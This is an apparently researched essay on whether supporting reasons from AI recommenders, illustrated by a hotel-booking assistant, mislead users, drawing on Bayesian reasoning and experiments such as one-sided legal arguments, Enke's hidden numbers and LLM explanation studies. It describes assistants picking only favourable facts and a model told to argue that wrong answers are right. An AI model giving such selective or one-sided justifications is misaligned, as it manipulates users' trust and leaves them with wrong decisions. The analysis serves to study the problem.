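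Booking a hotel is also a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the traveller knows a decent guesthouse and will book the recommended hotel only if she is at least 65% sure that it is right. Given only the recommendation, she is 60% sure and goes to the guesthouse. If she knows that the assistant shows four good facts whenever it can, seeing them makes her 71% sure, and she books. Over 1,000 recommendations, she books 841 hotels, of which 247 are wrong. If she saw all ten facts, she would book only when at least six were favourable, and 66 of her 576 bookings would be wrong.

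She now accepts 247 wrong recommendations, whereas without reasons she would have accepted none. The conclusion of the argument against supporting facts is therefore true of her, even though she is perfectly rational. But she is not misled, because she also accepts 594 good hotels, so 71% of the recommendations she accepts are good, more than the 65% she requires. A count of wrong acceptances is therefore not enough to establish that an explanation misled anyone.

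Her average belief is a better test. It is 60%, based on 71% for the 841 recommendations with a list and about 4% for the 159 without one. A traveller who takes every list at face value and ignores the absence of one has an average belief of 88%. If explanations raise users' average confidence across good and bad recommendations, users must be making some mistake in how they read them, unless they were underconfident to begin with.

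### Counting the same reason twice

The traveller can also go wrong by treating the recommendation and the facts as separate evidence when they overlap. Suppose the assistant recommends only hotels that are close to the station, include breakfast, have new rooms and allow free cancellation. All four facts are then true whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the traveller should stay at 60%. If she moves to 93%, she has counted the facts twice, because the assistant's record of 60% already reflects them.

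The earlier calculation avoids this problem, since its figures of 0.7 and 0.4 describe hotels that the assistant has already recommended.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, discusses this error in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who weighs the reasons on each side and decides. His decision gives them a reason to act, but it is meant to settle what their existing reasons require. If they add it to those reasons, they count the same considerations twice. Raz therefore calls a legitimate authority's decision a pre-emptive reason, one that replaces the reasons it rests on. A booking assistant has no authority over the traveller, but the counting problem is the same. She can rely on the assistant's record or weigh the facts herself, but she should not give full weight to both.

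A fact that played no part in a recommendation may be new evidence for the user, whereas the recommendation already reflects the reasons used to make it. For example, if the assistant chose a hotel for its commission and then looked up the distance to the station, the recommendation does not reflect that distance.

Facts can also overlap. "The rooms are new" and "the hotel refurbished its rooms last year" state nearly the same fact. Counting it once raises the traveller's confidence from 60% to 72%, but counting it twice raises it to 82%. An assistant can easily lengthen its list this way without writing anything false.

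### When a better story is less probable

The traveller may also find the recommendation more believable because the four facts fit together. A hotel by the station with new rooms, breakfast and flexible booking sounds like a well-run place for people with early trains. Philosophers call this kind of fit coherence, and many regard it as an indication of truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*.

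Peter Klein and Ted Warfield challenged that view in *What Price Coherence?* (1994). They describe a detective who has several credible witnesses to a murder by a Mr Dunnit, and another credible witness who reports seeing him 200 miles away at the time. Her beliefs do not fit together well. She then comes to believe that Dunnit has an identical twin, and that the distant witness saw the twin. Her beliefs now fit together, but there are more of them that could be false. Adding a claim to a set cannot make the whole set more probable, because the set is true only if every claim in it is true.

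Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepts the proof but denies that it does much damage to coherentism. He argues that we should assess each belief individually, not the set as a whole. Adding the belief about the twin makes the detective's whole story less probable, but it makes it more probable that Dunnit is the murderer.

The hotel example shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the builders next door are working this month and guests still sleep well. The assistant adds that the builders never start before ten. If that is true in three quarters of the cases where the first two claims hold, the probability that all three are true is 30%. The added detail makes the story better even though it is less probable. But if the traveller confirms that the builders start late, she should become more confident of a good night's sleep, which is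 what she cares about.

Merricks's reply works for facts she can confirm. It is less reassuring when the added claims are guesses, because a guess does not become evidence by making the story fit. Later work did not restore a general link between coherence and truth either. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of claims is more probable, even when other things are equal.

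Agreement is good evidence when it comes from separate sources. If four guests who have never met all describe a hotel as quiet, it probably is. The assistant's four facts come from one source that chose them to support the same conclusion, so we should expect them to agree.

### What has to fail

Free information cannot make a rational user worse off on average if she understands where it came from. She could always ignore the explanation and act on the recommendation alone, so she will depart from that choice only when she has good reason to. For an explanation to mislead her, at least one of these conditions has to fail:

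- **She knows the selection rule**, or gives sensible weight to the possible rules.
- **She knows what the assistant had to choose from.** Four good points out of four and four out of ten call for very different conclusions, and a fact the assistant never looked for should not count as one it hid.
- **She knows how much each fact bears on her own choice**, including how far the facts overlap with each other and with the recommendation.
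- **She draws the right conclusion from all this.** Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, presents a mathematical difficulty for the Bayesian treatment of such evidence, connected with uncertainty about logic itself. The hotel, with two possibilities and ten yes-or-no facts, is simple enough to escape it.

Only the last condition concerns her reasoning; the others concern what she knows, and even a careful person can lack that knowledge. If the assistant introduces its list with "here is what we looked at", she may reasonably believe that it examined four things and found all of them good. She will then reach 93% without any mistake in her arithmetic. Experiments on selective evidence suggest that users who know an adviser picked the facts may still fail to allow for it, but the list can mislead the traveller even if she doesn't make that mistake.

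## Why people give added reasons too much weight

A traveller who reads the four facts and forgets that the assistant picked them will be 93% sure of the hotel when she should be 71% sure. Psychologists and economists have studied how people handle selected evidence, often in tasks where the researchers could calculate or measure the right answer. Most of these experiments don't involve advice from computers. They test more generally whether supporting facts raise confidence and whether people discount too little for how an adviser chose the facts, which are the argument's last two premises.

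### Hearing only one side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short legal cases adapted from real ones. In one, a union representative sues a drugstore for false arrest. He had been talking to employees on the shop floor when the manager told him to use a back room, leave or face arrest. For each case, all the students read the background. Some then read only the arguments of the plaintiff (the person suing), some only the defendant's, some both and some neither. They then guessed how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors were other students who had read both sides.

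The students knew they were missing the other side's arguments. The instructions told them repeatedly that the jurors had both sides' arguments, and explained that the side each student read was chosen at random. The arguments also added no facts to the background and were easy to predict. For example, the background mentioned that the union contract allowed the store to insist on the back room, so a student who had read only Thornton's arguments could have guessed that the store would cite the contract.

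The first experiment had 137 students and six cases. Each student gave a best guess and a range that they had to be 90% sure contained the true number, so a narrower range means more confidence.

| What the student read | Average guess (jurors out of 20) | Average width of the range | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21 |
| Plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22 |
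| Defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Both sides' arguments | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18 |

Students who had read only one side's arguments tended to favour that side. They were also slightly more confident than students who had read both sides, although those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on how well the available information fits together. A reader who sees two conflicting cases is therefore less sure than one who sees a single, consistent case.

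One result in the table also favours the defenders of one-sided explanations. Students who read one side's arguments were off by 22 or 18 points, an average of 20, and students who read no arguments were off by 21. The arguments pulled the guesses towards one party without making them worse overall, perhaps because even one side's case gives some idea of what will sway a jury. An explanation misleads only if it leaves the user worse off than no explanation would, and by that test these arguments did little harm to accuracy. But the students who read one side were too confident, and should have been less confident than people who had read both.

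Spoken arguments swayed students more than written ones. Another 203 students watched videos of actors arguing two of the cases, for nearly four minutes a side. Those who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer guessed 12.6 jurors on average, and those who saw only the defendant's guessed 7.7. The gap was almost five jurors, compared with about three and a half for the same two cases on paper.

In the last experiment, 149 students read one side of each case. Before guessing, half of them had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This reduced the gap between the two sides' readers from 7.1 jurors to 2.7. On average, the students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so they did not have a low opinion of the other side. They seem not to have thought about it until they were asked.

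The bias was largest when both sides had persuasive arguments and neither was clearly better. A hotel with four good points and six bad ones of similar importance comes close to this. If nine of the ten facts were favourable, leaving out the unfavourable one would matter much less.

### Averaging the visible numbers

Unlike a legal case, the task in Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) has a formula for accounting for missing information. Participants in Bonn estimated the average of six numbers and earned more the closer their estimates were.

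1. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and could draw the same number more than once.
2. The participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100.
3. An information source looked at the other five. If the participant had guessed "above", it showed every number above 100. If the participant had guessed "below", it showed every number below 100. When it had fewer than three of these, it made up the three with others.
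4. The participant estimated the average.

Nobody could start until they had answered questions about how the source worked.

In one task the participant saw 150, guessed "above", and then saw 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers stayed hidden. They had to be below 100, so each was 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average. Counting both as 70 gives the best estimate:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

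Someone who averages only the four visible numbers gets 130. The median answer, the middle one when all answers are sorted, was 120. A control group also saw a 70 on the screen for each hidden number. Participants could have worked out the 70s themselves, but the control group's median answer was 110. Over the whole experiment, the 74 people who had to allow for hidden numbers could expect to earn €6.33 from their estimates, and the 38 in the control group €10.32.

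On average across all tasks, answers were about halfway between the correct estimate and the one that ignores the hidden numbers. But few people regularly made half the correction. About half of the participants followed a stable method, and 87% of those made either the full correction or none. The other participants were inconsistent from task to task, but also leaned towards the visible numbers. If travellers are similar, some will read the four facts and arrive at 71% while others arrive at 93%, and few will discount the facts by the average amount.

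People might make this mistake because they notice that numbers are missing but find the correction too difficult, or because they never think of the missing numbers. Enke's three further tests all support the second explanation.

- He removed the selection. The computer now drew eight numbers and showed four of them at random, so the best estimate simply counted each hidden number as 100. People ignored the hidden numbers about as much as before.
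- He made the visible numbers harder to average while leaving the hidden ones easy. Every hidden number was a 70, but some participants saw 150, 104, 148 and 114 where others saw four 130s. People with the harder arithmetic ignored the hidden 70s more often.
- He repeated the basic version with 75 new participants and gave another 72 a short reminder, on the screen, about the numbers they could not see. The reminder cut the neglect by about half.

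The reminder works much like Brenner and colleagues' question about the other side. Both reduced the bias by at least half without giving people any new evidence.

Participants who first practiced on six similar tasks, learning the true average after each round, still ignored the hidden numbers as much as anyone else. Laziness does not explain much of this. Slower participants did better, but the connection was so weak that a person who ignored the hidden numbers would have needed about four extra minutes per task to get it right, and people spent only 48 seconds on average.

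Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same mistake in an investment game in which people could learn from others' outcomes. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors avoid bad projects, so the visible results make investing look better than it is.

### An adviser with something to hide

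Enke's information source had nothing to gain from a high estimate, whereas a booking company gains from a booking. The theory of unravelling predicts that buyers will treat silence from an adviser who gains from a sale as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this prediction with 324 participants, who played in pairs for 45 rounds.

In each round, the sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should reveal the number, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

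Senders revealed about 95% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. Hiding a 2 was more profitable than revealing it, because receivers who had no feedback on earlier rounds guessed about 2.25 on average when senders revealed nothing.

Receivers treated silence as bad news, but not as bad as it was. Their average guess of 2.25 was well below 3, the average of the five numbers, but still too high. After the game, receivers without feedback thought that senders had revealed about 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was above 40%, so they imagined that silent senders often had a middling number. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, 84 new participants also guessed too high, averaging 3.4 when the hidden number averaged 2.6.

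In some groups the players switched roles at random. Many people who were too trusting as receivers still hid low numbers as senders when it paid to do so. Similarly, a traveller who has written a flattering advertisement for her own flat may read the hotel's list without questioning it. Receivers did about as badly when Jin and colleagues multiplied the payments by ten.

Players who learned the secret number after every round of this game ended up close to what the theory predicts. Late in the session, some players saw general statistics on how often senders had revealed each number, but these were not enough to have the same effect. In the version of the study published in 2021, Jin and colleagues still conclude that many receivers are too trusting unless they get repeated feedback.

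Enke's participants also got feedback and did not improve, but they had far fewer rounds and no opponent with an obvious motive. The traveller is worse off than either group because she gets only one round per trip, and by the time she arrives she may not remember what the explanation left out.

### Hearing why something is true

People can also become more confident even when nobody has hidden anything from them, because thinking about why something would be true makes it seem more likely. Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), covers experiments in which explaining or imagining a possibility made people report more confidence that it was true.

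Koehler argues that to explain a claim, people have to assume temporarily that it is true and then ask how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, weigh the evidence and look for further information, which makes the alternatives seem less plausible. For example, a traveller who works out why a hotel near the station would suit her pictures herself staying there, but doesn't do the same for the guesthouse across town.

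In those experiments people produced the explanations themselves, whereas the traveller only reads one. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) tested explanations that people read, using five claims about history, health and social policy. One claim was that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also read an explanation, which said that people kept away from infected individuals, rats and fleas, that healthy people left home only when they had to, and that the rich escaped to the country.

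In the first experiment, with 130 participants, average confidence in the claims was 59% without an explanation and 70% with one. The sentences about the Black Death describe how quarantine would have worked but offer little evidence, such as lower death rates in the towns that used it, that quarantine ended the plague.

Later experiments put the claims into conversations and varied the speaker. The claim about the Black Death came either from a high-school student or from a senior researcher at an institute for global health. The largest of these experiments had 959 participants, whose average confidence was as follows.

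| Speaker | Claim only | Claim with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 49% | 60% |
| Expert | 65% | 70% |

An explanation raised participants' belief in a non-expert's claim by 11 points and in an expert's by 5. Participants believed a non-expert who explained a claim almost as much as an expert who only stated it. Explanations also made speakers seem more reliable. In an earlier experiment with 52 people, speakers who explained themselves scored 58 out of 100 for reliability, compared with 45 for those who did not. Tešić and Hahn estimate that around 90% of the effect on confidence in that experiment arose because explanations made the speaker seem more reliable. The estimate is based on correlations in a small sample, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

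It can be reasonable to trust a speaker more for explaining, because someone who can describe how a thing works usually knows more about it. But this inference is much weaker for a language model, which can also explain wrong answers fluently. A user who judges the model as she would judge a person may mistake its fluency for knowledge.

These experiments support the premise that explanations raise confidence, and the effect appeared for all five claims. It is harder to tell whether the extra confidence was a mistake, because the explanations were good (other people had rated them between 5.1 and 6.4 out of 7) and Tešić and Hahn did not compare true claims with false ones. They also did not measure the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate how well they understand how things work.

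### Longer lists and empty reasons

An adviser can also add reasons to make a list longer. Petty and Cacioppo (1984) varied the number and quality of the arguments in messages to students, and whether the issue would affect the students personally. When the issue would not affect them, students agreed more with a message that had three strong and three weak arguments than with one that had only the three strong ones. When it would affect them, adding the weak arguments did not increase agreement. Petty and Cacioppo concluded that people with little at stake treat the number of arguments as a reason to agree, while people with more at stake think about the content of the arguments.

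A traveller who will stay in the hotel herself cares about the choice, so she will probably read more like the students with something at stake. She may not if she is booking for a colleague or looking at her twentieth listing of the evening.

Irrelevant reasons can also make an explanation more satisfying. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings, and added irrelevant neuroscience to some of them. According to Tešić and Hahn, non-experts found the bad explanations significantly more satisfying with the neuroscience than without it. In one experiment, bad explanations with neuroscience scored about as well as good explanations without it. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found the effect again in 2015, and found that people preferred longer explanations whether or not they mentioned the brain. Tešić and Hahn suggest that the neuroscience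 made the writer sound like an expert, which would fit their own results, though they did not test it. The raters also judged only how satisfying the explanations were, which is not quite the same as how convincing they were.

Citations seem to have a similar effect in chatbot answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. People reported more trust in answers that had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

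A **placebo explanation** looks like a reason but contains no information about why the system recommended something. Evidence on whether placebos raise trust is mixed. Ooge, Kato and Verbert report in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* that Eiband and colleagues (2019) found placebos could produce similar levels of trust to real explanations. They also report that Nourani and colleagues, in contrast, found people tended to think an image recognition system was less accurate when it gave placebos.

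Ooge and colleagues ran a test on Wiski, a website that recommends mathematics exercises. They divided 37 teenagers into three groups. Each teenager did five exercises and, after each one, saw the screen assigned to their group.

- One group got a real explanation. It said that the next exercise matched the student's level, estimated how many attempts the student would need, and charted how many attempts similar students had needed.
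- Another group read that the site recommended the exercise because "this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated".
- The third group got a recommendation and no explanation.

Students with real explanations gave higher scores on a combined measure of trust, which covered qualities such as the site's competence and honesty, but not significantly higher scores on a single question about whether they trusted the recommendations. The placebo did not differ significantly from no explanation on any measure, and the placebo group gave the lowest median ratings of the three for competence and integrity. Each group had only 12 or 13 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. One student who received real explanations said, "I didn't really read the explanation".

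The placebo results may not carry over to the Lisbon hotel, because a placebo fails as soon as someone reads it carefully. A traveller who thinks about "free cancellation" will find that it is true and useful to her, so she will have no particular reason to become suspicious.

### When another reason backfires

Extra reasons do not always persuade. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) described a **dilution effect**, in which irrelevant information weakens the impact of relevant information. One possible cause is that people average the reasons they hear when they should add them. Suppose the traveller gives the station 9 points out of 10 and free cancellation 8, and the assistant then mentions that the lobby has free umbrellas, which she gives 3. If she adds the points, the hotel's score rises from 17 to 20. If she averages them, it falls from 8.5 to 6.7, even though free umbrellas don't make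 the hotel worse.

A weak reason can also be less convincing than no reason. Brown University (2011) describes experiments by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman on what they call the weak evidence effect. In one of their examples, about the future of hybrid and electric cars, a bill would give buyers a $250 tax credit. The credit would make the cars a little more attractive, but people who hear evidence of this kind can judge the outcome it supports less likely than people who hear no evidence.

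Some of that doubt could be rational, since an advocate with better support than a $250 credit would probably have mentioned it. But Fernbach and colleagues tested and rejected this interpretation. They argue that people focus on the weak cause they are given and stop thinking about others, which for electric cars might include fuel prices and better batteries. Enke's participants made a similar mistake when they averaged only the numbers they could see. Considering only the reasons they are shown makes people overconfident when those reasons are strong and underconfident when they are weak.

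Long lists can make people suspicious too. Shu and Carlson (2014) found that when people knew a source wanted to persuade them, favourable claims about a product or service improved their impressions up to the third claim. Their impressions then declined, because a fourth claim made them sceptical of all the others. Impressions did not peak at three claims when the source had no such motive.

Experts may be harder than other people to persuade with positive explanations. Ye and Johnson's auditors responded well to justifications, but in another experiment from 1995, with 41 auditors, a system's negative explanations changed their judgments and its positive ones did not. The negative explanations may have had more effect because auditors, unlike most travellers, are trained and paid to look for problems.

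The effect of an extra reason depends on how the reader judges the reasons together. Readers who only count the reasons will find almost any addition persuasive, while those who average their strength will be more persuaded only if the new reason is stronger than the average of those already listed. Giving reasons is most likely to backfire when a weak one is given alone, or when the list is long and the reader is thinking about what the adviser wants.

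The four Lisbon facts avoid most of these risks. They are all relevant and about equally important, so none dilutes the rest, and together they do not look weak. Their one weakness is that a fourth fact may make the traveller suspicious, because she knows the booking company wants her to book. The company could fix that by showing three facts whenever it can find three.

But three good facts are easier to find than four, especially for a bad hotel. With the probabilities used earlier, the assistant could find at least four for 62% of its wrong recommendations, and at least three for 83% of the wrong ones and nearly all of the right ones. A traveller who knows the rule should therefore be 64% sure after reading three facts and 71% sure after reading four. If Shu and Carlson are right, the shorter list would arouse less suspicion, even though it is weaker evidence.

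## Trust: do users accept more wrong recommendations?

If the argument against supporting facts is right, users accept more wrong recommendations when given reasons than they would without them. The experiments on one-sided arguments and hidden numbers make this plausible, but most of them measured what people believed, not whether they followed a computer's advice. Several newer experiments test this directly by giving some people an AI's answer with an explanation and others the same answer alone, then comparing what each group accepts.

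### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust and reliance are properties of the user, while **trustworthiness** is the extent to which the system deserves that trust. A booking assistant that is right 60% of the time is equally trustworthy whether travellers love it or have never heard of it. An explanation can change a traveller's trust within a minute without changing how often the assistant is right.

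People's trust ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation deserves trust. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which people saw language-model answers with either genuine or unfaithful explanations. People rated the two kinds of explanation equally trustworthy when they saw only one kind at a time.

Trust can also match trustworthiness without helping the user to choose. A traveller who knows that the assistant is right 60% of the time may trust it to that degree and still not know which four recommendations in ten to refuse. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found something similar when they showed people an AI's confidence in each answer. According to Palod and colleagues, the confidence scores made people's trust match the AI's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with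 the same score.

An explanation may both help people check an answer and discourage them from checking it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people classify prices with help from an AI, and showed some of them which features each recommendation was based on. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer cases of people giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more such cases. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but not the trust, so the links between trust and behaviour are correlations that may have other causes.

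### Why counting acceptances is not enough

Suppose that an assistant makes 1,000 hotel recommendations, of which 600 are right. Without reasons, travellers accept half of each kind. The company then adds supporting facts, and bookings rise from 500 to 700. The rise is compatible with very different effects on the travellers:

| | Right hotels booked | Wrong hotels booked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
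| Without reasons | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| With reasons, if travellers judge better | 540 | 160 | 700 |
| With reasons, if they book more of everything | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| With reasons, if the facts flatter bad hotels most | 350 | 350 | 700 |

The company's sales figures would be identical in the last three rows, although overreliance falls in one and rises sharply in another.

A single accuracy figure can hide a similar mixture. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians in dermatology who saw an AI's answer and its sources corrected 110 of their wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

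### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory uses those two figures to separate how well people detect something from how readily they report it. Researchers developed it for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, where operators can report more aircraft because they see them better or because they have started reporting every smudge.

We can model each recommendation as giving the traveller an impression of how good the hotel is. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but some bad hotels also sound good, so the impressions overlap. She accepts a recommendation when her impression of it is above some threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong recommendations. **Willingness to accept** is how low she sets the threshold.

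Nobody can see the impressions, but the acceptance rates reveal these quantities if we assume that both kinds of impression follow bell curves of the same width. We first convert each rate into a position on the bell curve, its z-score. A rate of 50% has a z-score of 0, 69% is about 0.5, 84% is about 1 and 31% is about −0.5. Then:

discrimination = z(right recommendations accepted) − z(wrong recommendations accepted)

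willingness to accept = the average of the same two z-scores

(Textbooks call the first quantity d′, and usually report the second with its sign reversed, as the "criterion".)

A traveller who accepts 69% of right recommendations and 31% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 1 and a willingness of 0. If a friend then praises the assistant and she lowers her threshold, she might accept 84% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Her discrimination is still 1, so she judges hotels as well as before, but she accepts many more wrong recommendations. Someone who accepts equal shares of right and wrong recommendations has a discrimination of 0, whatever those shares are.

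In these terms, the worry about supporting facts is mostly that they raise willingness and leave discrimination where it was.

### A case for every answer

Palod and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the worry closely. They used hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's top engineering colleges, and recruited high-school graduates online, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. (The percentages for two of the conditions fit 24 people better.)

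Each participant judged whether eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were correct. Four were right and four were wrong. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four drawn at random. Participants earned $3, plus $0.25 for each correct judgement.

The conditions differed in what people saw besides the problem and the answer:

- **Answer alone:** nothing else.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer was correct. A second model wrote it after the first had answered, on the instruction to explain why the answer was right, even when it was wrong.
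- **Two-sided explanation:** reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not, also from the second model.
- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that DeepSeek R1 generated before answering.
- **Reasoning summary:** a short version of that text from a third model.

The reasons in the one-sided explanations are added in the strictest sense, because the model that wrote them had no part in producing the answer. That model also acted as a clever arguer, in Yudkowsky's sense. The last two columns below are calculated from the acceptance rates using the formulas above.

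| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Discrimination | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
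| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 0.22 |

People who saw only the answer could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. One-sided explanations made people more willing to accept both, but acceptance rose by 13.6 percentage points for right answers and only 3.8 for wrong ones, so people also got better at telling them apart. With two-sided explanations, people were about as willing to accept an answer as when they saw it alone, and they were better at telling whether it was right.

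Palod and colleagues summarise these results differently, describing reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and concluding that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their figures, which show better discrimination with every kind of explanation than with none, and the best discrimination with the reasoning trace. They also write that, compared with the answer alone, only two-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the same is true of reasoning summaries.

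The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation, although the paper says that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces increased it. A footnote attributes the high rate without explanations to the participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer on its own. That is sensible, but a defender of explanations would make the same argument.

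The confusion comes partly from how false trust is measured. False trust can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, if their acceptance of right answers rises even more. This happened with one-sided explanations.

The experiment is also too small to settle the question. The appendix compares the other conditions only with the two-sided one, so it omits the comparison needed to test the worry, between one-sided explanations and the answer alone. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives the 3.8-point rise in wrong acceptances a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The differences in discrimination have margins of error of about 0.5, so a repeat experiment could easily rank the conditions in another order.

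The appendix better supports a narrower claim. The odds that a person accepted a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, because people with one-sided explanations also accepted more right answers. People with two-sided explanations did judge more accurately than people who saw only the answer.

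The traveller who knows nothing about Lisbon most resembles the participants who said they could not solve the problem. When these participants saw one-sided explanations, 53.6% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 54.3% when they saw the answer alone and 45.9% when they saw two-sided explanations. One-sided explanations seem to have been more useful to people who thought they could solve the problem given more time. Their judgements were correct 61.0% of the time with a one-sided explanation and 47.4% of the time with the answer alone. These groups are small, and Palod and colleagues did not test the differences between them, but it makes sense that an argument would help most when the reader can partly follow it.

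### When the advice is usually right

Palod and colleagues made half of the answers in this experiment wrong so that false trust would be common enough to study. Few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong that often, and being willing to accept advice helps users more when more of the advice is right.

If the AI were right nine times in ten and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would judge about 59 out of 100 answers correctly with the answer alone, 66 with two-sided explanations and 71 with one-sided ones. One-sided explanations do better than two-sided ones when the AI is right more than about 64% of the time, assuming that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, two-sided explanations would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about five times as bad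 as rejecting a right one. These figures are only a rough guide, because people would probably also accept more answers from an AI that they knew to be good.

A larger experiment tested advice that was right most of the time. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth years 15 written cases each, making 3,855 decisions. For each case:

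1. The student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses.
2. The student predicted how informative the AI's advice would be.
3. The student saw the advice, which came from GPT-4o and was right about 73% of the time.
4. The student divided the 100 points again.

Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the clinical reasons for it, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a high white blood cell count. The more points students put on the correct diagnosis, the more they earned and the more was donated to patients. The table gives the average probability that students assigned to the correct diagnosis after receiving the advice.

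| | Advice without explanation | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations therefore improved the result by 6.3 points when the AI was right and worsened it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The abstract instead gives 4.3 and 4.6 points, which would produce an overall gain of only about 1.9 points. But the overall gain it reports is 3.2 points, which agrees with the table. Either way, explanations helped on average because the AI was right so often. They would have done net harm only if the AI had been right less than about half the time.

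Explanations helped on average, but they harmed students who started with the right diagnosis and then received wrong advice from the AI. Before the advice, these students gave the right diagnosis a probability of 79.9%. This fell to 35.7% after a bare recommendation and to 21.3% after a recommendation with reasons, so most of the fall occurred with the recommendation alone. Reasons helped students who started with a wrong diagnosis and received right advice by a similar amount. These students ended up giving the right diagnosis a probability of 88.4% with reasons and 74.6% without.

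Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate each student seemed to think the AI was. If a student considers all five diagnoses equally likely and the AI is right 73% of the time, she should give its choice a probability of 73%. If she gives it 88%, she is treating the AI as though it were right 88% of the time. Bayes' rule allows the same calculation whatever probabilities she starts with.

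By this measure, students who saw no reasons behaved as though the AI's accuracy were 83.9% when it was right and 75.8% when it was wrong. With reasons, the figures rose to 88.2% and 79.2%. Students therefore gave the advice more weight when they saw reasons, by nearly the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. Averaged over right and wrong advice, their implied estimate of the AI's accuracy rose from about 82% to about 86%, further above the true figure of 73%. The hotel calculation led us to expect this kind of unjustified rise in average confidence if reasons mislead users. However, students already overestimated the AI's accuracy without reasons, so the reasons account for only part of the error.

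The paper is less clear about discrimination. It states in the text that explanations reduced an index of discrimination, but a table note gives an increase from 0.204 to 0.258. A higher index would not indicate better judgement, because the index measures the gap between how far students moved their probabilities after right and wrong advice, and they moved further after wrong advice.

Reasons still misled students when the AI gave probabilities instead of a single diagnosis. When the AI was wrong and offered a spread such as 60%, 30% and 10%, adding reasons lowered the probability students gave the correct diagnosis by 6.6 points. When it named one diagnosis, the drop was 3.1 points and not statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues suggest that students treat probabilities alone as a weak signal, and that a coherent explanation removes their doubt.

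### More agreement, no better decisions

Screening early-stage innovations, unlike diagnosis, usually has no known correct answer. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 such innovations and make 3,002 decisions about which should go forward. Some people worked unaided, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with written reasons.

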